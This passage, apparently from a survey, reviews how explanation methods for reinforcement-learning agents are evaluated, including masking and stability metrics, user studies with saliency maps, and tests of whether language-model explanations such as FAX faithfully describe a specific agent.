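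One remedy is to train a new model without the masked inputs, so that their absence is no longer unfamiliar to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this approach, called ROAR (remove and retrain). An explanation scores well if removing its top-ranked inputs hurts the retrained model's performance more than removing random ones. But ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained, which is a serious drawback when explaining a policy. Engelhardt and colleagues' original Hopper agent depended on nearly all its readings, while most agents trained without one of them did well. ROAR would have penalized an explanation that correctly listed the readings the original agent used.

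### Advantages built into the comparison

Xiong and colleagues invented the method that scored best on most of their masking tests. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and they published their code. But several features of the benchmark put SARFA and the blur method at a disadvantage.

A test's result can depend on how it ranks inputs. An input with a score of −5 can rank first if the test goes by absolute size, or last if it counts negative scores as low. Xiong and colleagues tried both rankings and reported the better result. SARFA and the blur method never produce negative scores, so both rankings gave them the same result, while the other methods got the better of two. Someone using an explanation has to choose a ranking without knowing which will do better.

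PGI and PGU also measure only the change in the output for the action being explained. If noise in a reading lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, PGI counts the reading as important. SARFA is designed to give such a reading a score of 0, so it does worse on PGI even when it works as intended. The blur method differs from these metrics in another way, because it adds up the changes in all the outputs. Xiong and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that LIME did well on the noise metrics because it explains the same single action that the metrics measure.

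The blur method was also designed for images, where neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene. A list of readings has no such order, since a lander's height may come next to its sideways speed, so poor results on these lists are not evidence against the method's maps of Atari screens.

All four fidelity metrics score one decision at a time in recorded states. *IMPACT-VLA* shows how much this can matter for a robot. In its closed-loop removal test, the ranking based on the immediate change in the action scored 0.670 for lost success, against 0.810 for the ranking based on complete attempts and 0.278 for a random ranking. Its closed-loop tests did not fully agree either. Ranking blocks by the effect of removing each one separately beat the immediate-change ranking when the test removed the top blocks (0.780 against 0.670) but not when it kept only those blocks (0.017 against 0.030),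 though the second difference is too small to be reliable.

### A constant map is perfectly stable

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are generally more stable than perturbation methods. On CartPole, for example, integrated gradients has an RIS of about 14 and SARFA has one of about 54. But the order varies between environments. SARFA is the second most stable of the seven methods on the basketball game, and GradientSHAP is the least stable of the five on Pong.

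*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) explains that RIS uses percentage changes because each method's scores have their own range, which makes absolute changes hard to compare. On an absolute measure, dividing all of a method's scores by a thousand would make it a thousand times more stable. But percentages exaggerate changes in small scores. An increase of 0.04 is a 400% change from 0.01 but an 8% change from 0.50. SARFA gives a score at or near zero to any input that doesn't specifically affect the chosen action, so some of its apparent instability may come from dividing by tiny numbers.

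Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a constant explanation is the most stable. If a method scores the lander's speed 0.1 and its tilt 0.9 in every state, E(x) − E(x′) is always zero, and so is RIS. The method could produce these scores without running the policy, and it would produce the same scores for a policy with random weights.

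Constant scores are not always wrong, however. For the throttle rule 0.9 × speed + 0.1 × tilt, the constant gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 describe the rule exactly. Stability can't distinguish these correct scores from the reversed ones. A measure that Yeh and colleagues call infidelity can:

infidelity = average over I of [ I · E(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a perturbation, and I · E(x) is the change in output that the explanation predicts. It is calculated by multiplying each input's change by its score and adding the results. The formula then squares the difference between the predicted and actual changes. Lowering speed by 1 lowers the throttle by 0.9. The correct scores predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The reversed scores predict a drop of 0.1, so their squared error is 0.64.

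Yeh and colleagues also show that averaging a method's scores over nearby inputs can both increase stability and reduce infidelity, so stability and fidelity do not always conflict. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that describing the model at one point still conflicts with describing it over the surrounding area.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly, as with the decision tree that splits on the lander's height. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* restricts its discussion to cases where the model is robust to the perturbation but the explanation isn't. The RIS formula in XRL-Bench has no such restriction, so it can penalise a method for a correct change. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also reports that existing measures may unfairly penalise changes in an explanation. Stability under random changes doesn't guarantee safety from deliberate attacks either. *Malicious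 Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that attackers can distort explanations of RL agents.

### Three explanations, three winners

Well-defined criteria can disagree even without noise or sampling error, so the disagreement in XRL-Bench need not come from careless design. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four inputs. Its score is 20 when all the inputs are present, and removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns a number to every input and so identifies the top two.

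| Numbers given to inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost by keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Score lost by removing the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, which is all that infidelity tests in this example. But the inputs interact: removing input 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing input 4 alone lowers it by 1, while removing both lowers it by 19, because inputs 1 and 2 are nearly useless without input 3 or 4. Adding inputs never lowers the score in this model, so the disagreement doesn't depend on strange behaviour. The example proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show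 that they are common.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria, including PGI and PGU, as combinations of three choices. The first is which altered inputs to compare with the original. For this choice, AIM uses zeros and PGI uses noise.

A second choice is how to score the model's response to each altered input. AIM records whether the action changed, while PGI measures the size of the change in the output, regardless of direction. Suppose noise in a reading raises the output by 2 half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half. The average size of the change is 2, so the reading counts as important under PGI, but the average would be 0 if the test kept the signs.

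The last choice is how to combine results from different set sizes. In the four-input example, removing only the top-ranked input causes a drop of 12 for the first explanation, 3 for the second and 2 for the third. Removing the top two causes drops of 14, 15 and 19, which reverses the order. Averaging over both set sizes gives 13, 9 and 10.5, so the first explanation ranks first again and the second falls to last. XRL-Bench averages over every set size, which can hide this kind of reversal.

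The choice of perturbation can even determine in advance which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that different explanation methods have the lowest possible infidelity for different perturbations. If each perturbation is a tiny change to one input, the gradient is best. If each one sets a single input to zero, occluding one input at a time is best. If the perturbations remove random groups of inputs with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, the Shapley values are best. The last two results also require multiplying each score by the input's value. Comparing these methods under one kind of perturbation therefore mostly tests which of them was designed for it. Huber and colleagues found a similar effect in insertion tests on Atari agents, where the best method changed with the filling.

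Shanklin and colleagues, who think the right criterion depends on an explanation's purpose, consider the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. The Shapley values divide up the risk correctly, but they are poor advice for the applicant, because correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

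The same applies to a lander that crashes only when it is both tilted and low on fuel. A fair division of blame gives each factor half, but an engineer who wants to prevent the crash needs to know that fixing either one is enough.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Xiong and colleagues also describe a case in which an explanation helped engineers find a bug. In the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, NetEase's bots attacked twice before using a special move that experts use after a single attack. TabularSHAP's scores for the second attack pointed to an input that indicates whether the special move is available, which was 0. The engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface, which did not register that the bot was on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence. The case doesn't show whether the engineers would have found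 the bug as quickly with another method, or by simply looking at the availability input.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose turning such cases into a benchmark called EvalXRL. A language model that can write and run code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as it likes within a budget. It then tries to repair the agent. The repair score is

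(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

limited to values between 0 and 1, where P is the agent's performance in each condition. If the broken lander earns 20, a working one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 80, the score is 0.75. The same language model also attempts the repair without any explanation method. If it scores 0.5 that way, the method gets credit for only the other 0.25. Another control gives the model a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in fixing the fault once it is known.

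The planned faults include a cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads and used at rush hour, and a treasure-hunting agent whose discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. Rachum and colleagues expect the best method to vary by fault, which would mean no single ranking exists. They also expect at least one method to make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They had not yet run the benchmark when they published its design in August 2026.

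EvalXRL would not need to define faithfulness, and it includes a control without explanations, which XRL-Bench lacks. But a good repair score wouldn't prove that an explanation was true, because a false explanation can lead the model to the right file by luck, and the model may recognise a common bug from its training. The score also depends on how well the method is documented for the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces *CRAFTER-XAI-Bench*, which tests faithfulness more directly by checking whether an explanation describes how a particular agent behaves, and not just what is plausible in its environment.

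## Do explanations let people or language models predict the agent?

If an explanation gives an agent's real reasons, it should help someone predict what the agent will do. Researchers have tested this with students and online volunteers, and more recently with language models that read an explanation and predict the agent's behavior. Many studies also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent, but those ratings can rise even when predictions don't improve.

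### Spotting an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right answer by adding "hint" pixels to the top of each Atari frame. The pixels showed one agent the action a strong expert would most likely take, but were random for a control agent. Both agents learned to copy the expert by supervised learning instead of RL, and both reached human-level scores. The first agent could succeed by using the hints, but the researchers could not tell the two apart by watching them play.

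They showed 31 students videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with maps from the blur method. Each time, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent with useful hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The maps helped, and 21 students could now say that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels. The fault was unusually easy to see because the map highlighted pixels that have no role in the game, but 13 of the 31 students still failed to pick the control agent. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so part of the improvement may come from a second look. The students had to detect one known fault, which is easier than predicting an agent's actions.

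### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested description and prediction separately. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of a map, and participants predicted which one before seeing what it did.

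One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bar charts of the agent's Q-values split by reward type, and a fourth saw both. Participants saw the explanations only after making each prediction, so they could not read the answer from them. To do better, they had to learn something from one decision that applied to the next.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding effect of saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

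The scoring may favour the reward bars. One of the four basic ideas that earned credit was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as the agent's predictions of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of those 36 may have repeated what the screen showed them.

The bars also showed that the agent expected large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy and would hardly ever attack a friend. This was because it sometimes acted at random during training and hit friendly units, and its Q-values still included those accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the reward bars. They could not have found it by watching the agent, because its behaviour looked normal.

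No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and no explanation helped consistently. At four decision points, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly anyway. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At one of these points, the agent simply attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations often guessed this, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

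The people who gave the best descriptions were sometimes the worst at predicting. Anderson and colleagues had only about 30 people per group and looked for reasons after examining the results at each decision point, so their account of why explanations helped or hurt at a particular point is tentative. The lack of improvement over time is harder to dismiss, though 14 decisions may be too few to learn from.

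### Saliency maps added to summaries

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed participants video summaries of Pac-Man agents, with or without saliency maps. Some summaries showed important moments, which the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm chose by finding large gaps between Q-values, and others showed states the agent was likely to meet. People who saw important moments understood the agents significantly better, while adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance in most cases.

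The maps themselves may partly explain this result. They came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that highlights fewer things by following only the most relevant neuron through most of the network's convolutional layers. Randomising the network's weights changed the maps, but the maps did not depend enough on the last layers. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* acknowledges that they therefore don't distinguish well between actions. Such a map can hardly help a viewer work out why the agent went left instead of right, so the study is weak evidence against maps that do depend on the action.

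*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps that score whole objects did not improve people's predictions of the agent. Participants could match these maps to the right game scenes, but they predicted Pac-Man's behaviour equally well from plain screenshots. In some scenes the agent did what a person would do, so a screenshot was enough. The paper suggests testing the maps on scenes where a screenshot is not enough to predict the agent's behaviour.

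### Ratings of understanding and trust

Several recent studies measure people's opinions of explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining AI models other than RL agents, with or without a commentary written by a language model. The commentary raised their ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. A convincing false commentary might have raised both ratings too, so the increases are evidence only that the commentary was plausible.

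*CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, reports average ratings of 4.63 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.00 for predictability. The predictability rating measures whether people *felt* able to anticipate the agents' next moves. All the averages are consistent with eight participants, after rounding to the nearest hundredth, so the sample may have been very small.

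It isn't clear that a good explanation should raise trust, because people should trust an agent less if an explanation reveals a serious fault. For example, the students who learned that the Breakout agent was reading hints should have lost confidence in it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. The trial measured separately whether people could find the cause of a failure, how satisfied they were, how much mental effort they needed and how much they trusted the agent. One of its hypotheses was that explanations would increase trust.

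Questions with a right answer avoid this problem. Researchers have used several kinds:

- In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people predicted whether an agent would go up or down, and rated the explanations in a separate survey.
- In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), they ranked an agent's priorities, again with satisfaction rated separately.
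- *xSRL* (2024) divided 270 people into groups of 30 and asked what an agent would do and whether it had acted to reach its goal, avoid danger or respond to an attack.
- In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a faulty driving agent change its behaviour. Eight used an interactive system and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, which is too few for a firm comparison.

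The last of these tasks is closest to an engineer's work, because the researchers planted the fault and knew its cause. Asking why an agent acted is riskier, because the researchers' answer may be wrong. The network may compute nothing that corresponds to a human motive such as "avoiding danger", even though such motives are a natural way to describe an agent.

People may also correctly predict what a surrogate model will do but not what the original agent will do. Qian and colleagues gave people a readable surrogate of an Atari agent and asked them to work out the surrogate's action in selected states. In a separate task, people watched clips of the original agent and the surrogate and rated their trust in each. The first task tests whether people can follow the surrogate's rules, but following those rules can predict the original agent's actions only as well as the surrogate does.

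### Testing an explanation before giving it

Language models can turn the output of explanation methods into ordinary sentences, but they can also repeat its errors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) bases its explanations on a decision tree that imitates the agent. In its simulated search-and-rescue task, the trees chose the same action as the agent in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and its behaviour. In the worst case, the language model's explanation was therefore based on the wrong action about one time in six. Participants judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and used it to predict the agent's next move.

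*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, published by Jaechang Kim and colleagues in May 2026, adds a step that checks the text against the agent. The method, FAX, works as follows:

1. A language model receives a user's question, the state and the agent's action, and decides which tools to use. It has SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS, a search for counterfactual states, and state editing, which changes named features and runs the policy on the result.
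2. It writes a draft explanation from the tools' output.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and looks for those that rest only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or its own general knowledge.
4. It plans up to three tests for each of these claims. It can use only the counterfactual search and state editing here, because both check their results by running the agent itself.
5. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those it couldn't settle.

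Suppose a draft explanation is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the explanation. But the agent might still make it because iron usually turns up later. The test shows whether the action depends on the iron in the present state, not what the agent is preparing for.

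Kim and colleagues tested FAX on CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three DQN agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds and Item Hoarder for carrying more items, while Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. An explanation based only on general knowledge of the game would be much the same for all three, so a good score should require knowledge of the particular agent.

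The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent does something, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, ten ask when it would take a certain action, and ten ask about its plans. To score an explanation, another call to a language model turns it into five predictions. Each prediction gives a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. A program makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether the action matches the prediction. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

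The table gives averages over three runs. A language model also scored informativeness and fluency.

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX workflow without verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of verification | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
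| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every version written by a language model was fluent, so a reader could not have used style to tell which was more faithful. Without verification, the tools hardly helped. A language model that saw no output from SHAP or the other tools scored 0.14, and one that followed the full workflow up to the draft scored 0.17. The strongest baseline was the raw tool output, without any rewriting by a language model.

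FAX also rewrites its draft, which might have improved the score by itself. To check this, Kim and colleagues asked the language model to revise the same drafts by reflecting on what to keep or change, without testing anything. They then scored all the versions together. Reflection left the average at 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 0.40 and did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the tests.

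### What a score of 0.46 measures

A score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions a language model drew from the explanations were correct, not that 46% of the statements in them were true. These can differ because a true statement may be too vague to yield a correct prediction, and a prediction based on a false statement may be correct by luck. The score also depends on the evaluator. The FAX explanations scored 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 when Kim and colleagues scored the same texts again. With a smaller language model as evaluator, FAX scored 0.28, still ahead of the best baseline at 0.17.

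The scoring uses state editing, the same tool that FAX uses for verification. If FAX removes the iron, sees that the agent still makes a pickaxe, and reports this in its answer, the evaluator could propose the same edit and predict the result correctly without learning anything new about the agent. In a separate test on tabular data, Kim and colleagues reduced the weight of predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. The other versions in which a language model had tools could also use state editing. But FAX could run many more tests, and the study has no control that gives another version the same number of extra tests without aiming them at particular claims.

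The predictions also differ between explanations, so some explanations are easier to test successfully. For the lander, "the agent ignores the colour of the sky" might lead to five edits of the sky, none of which changes the action. All five predictions would be right, but the explanation would give no reason why the agent fired its engine. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading faithfulness together with informativeness, and suggest adding a fixed set of test states. A control that always predicted the agent's original action would also help, because it would show how many edits changed the action.

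All the tests concern the next action in an edited state, even when the user asked about the agent's plans. An explanation could predict that action correctly and be wrong about the following twenty, so FAX's score of 0.48 on questions about plans doesn't measure how well it describes a plan. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would predict the agents better after reading FAX's answers. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per question with verification, compared with 14,900 without it.

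A language model can score well on a familiar task because it knows the task, which is why the benchmark uses unusual agents. In the tests on tables of data, the models being explained predicted diabetes, reoffending or credit risk, and guessing would score about 0.5. A language model without any tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70. It could often guess those models' predictions from general knowledge, such as the link between blood sugar and diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. The score without tools fell to 0.60 in their table (their text gives 0.68), while FAX scored 0.71.

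### Running the text as a program

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests a written explanation by converting it into rules and letting the rules control the agent's environment. The researchers first record about 10,000 steps of an agent's behaviour and divide each reading into levels such as "low" and "high". For each action, a program groups the states in which the agent took it and looks for readings that stay at the same level within a group. A template turns these into sentences such as "I do this action when throughput is low and tilt is high". A language model only translates the user's question into a database query. When the researchers also had language models summarise the data, the models left some of it out and made mistakes.

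The same conditions then become rules. If a condition appears under several actions, the action the agent took most often in that condition takes priority. If a state fits no condition, the program uses the nearest one. The researchers compare the rules' actions with the agent's and run the rules for ten episodes.

With two levels per reading, the rules for CartPole matched the agent in about 73% of states but averaged only 17% of the highest score recorded in the tests. The rules for LunarLander matched it in 41% of states and lost points overall. In MountainCar, rules with five levels matched the agent in 92% of states and got the car up the hill in some episodes. Terra and colleagues explain that a few wrong actions in critical states can ruin an episode. Someone who took the CartPole text literally would therefore predict most of the agent's individual actions correctly but mispredict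 how the episode ends.

They also explained an agent that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas in a simulated network. The agent earned a reward of 11.08 over 20 steps. Rules with two levels matched its choices in 70% of states and earned 10.88, while rules with six levels matched them in 80% but earned 10.10. Some of the surrogates for LunarLander also matched their agent more often but earned less reward.

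This test is stricter than a reader's opinion because the text must specify an action for every state. It may still overestimate what a person could predict. The antenna explanations contained about 17 to 21 conditions, and if a state met none of them, a reader could not easily calculate which was nearest. As with a decision tree, the test also can't show whether the network uses the readings named in the text.

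### Describing the data or remembering the game

A language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of LunarLander, so the model may describe how landers usually behave instead of what this agent did. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models a state, the agent's action and attribution scores from integrated gradients. Experts rated the resulting explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness (whether they fit the game's physics and the agent's goal) and fidelity (whether they mention the inputs with the highest attribution scores).

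On LunarLander, OpenAI's o1-preview scored a perfect 2.00 on both measures. GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness from a single prompt, and 1.84 after several rounds of criticising and rewriting its answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.48 to 1.90 after training on o1-preview's explanations. These figures come from only 15 states per game.

Neither rating shows that an explanation is true of the agent. "The agent fires the left engine to reduce left tilt" is sound, but it would be false for the lander that reacts only to sideways speed. The fidelity rating checks the text against attribution scores that were already in the prompt, so a language model can get the top rating by repeating errors in those scores. FAX's tests are better evidence because they run the agent.

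In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a workshop paper of August 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues had GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 explain failures in a disguised version of LunarLander. To disguise the game, they removed every mention of its name and reversed the representation of the state. They gave the models the states, actions and rewards from the last steps of 44 failed flights. GPT-5 then graded all the explanations on six measures, including correctness, which it judged by comparing them with explanations written by people.

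Hiding the game kept the explanations' overall quality stable or improved it slightly. They became more concise and followed the instructions more closely, but correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on memorized knowledge of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data provided.

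That reading is plausible but uncertain. Knowing that the craft is supposed to land softly on a pad makes its speed and angle easier to interpret, so a model without this knowledge may do worse even if it uses the data carefully. The disguise was also light enough that a model might still recognise the game from two leg contacts or a final reward of −100, and the researchers say that it may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge. As a judge, GPT-5 may have favoured its own answers, and only one person checked its grades. The newest of the three models was a year old when the paper appeared.

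A stronger test would keep the game familiar and change the agent, as CRAFTER-XAI-Bench does. Two LunarLander agents could fly almost identical paths even if one reacted to tilt and the other to sideways speed. The language models in the LunarLander study saw only the flights and never ran the policies, so they could not have told such agents apart.
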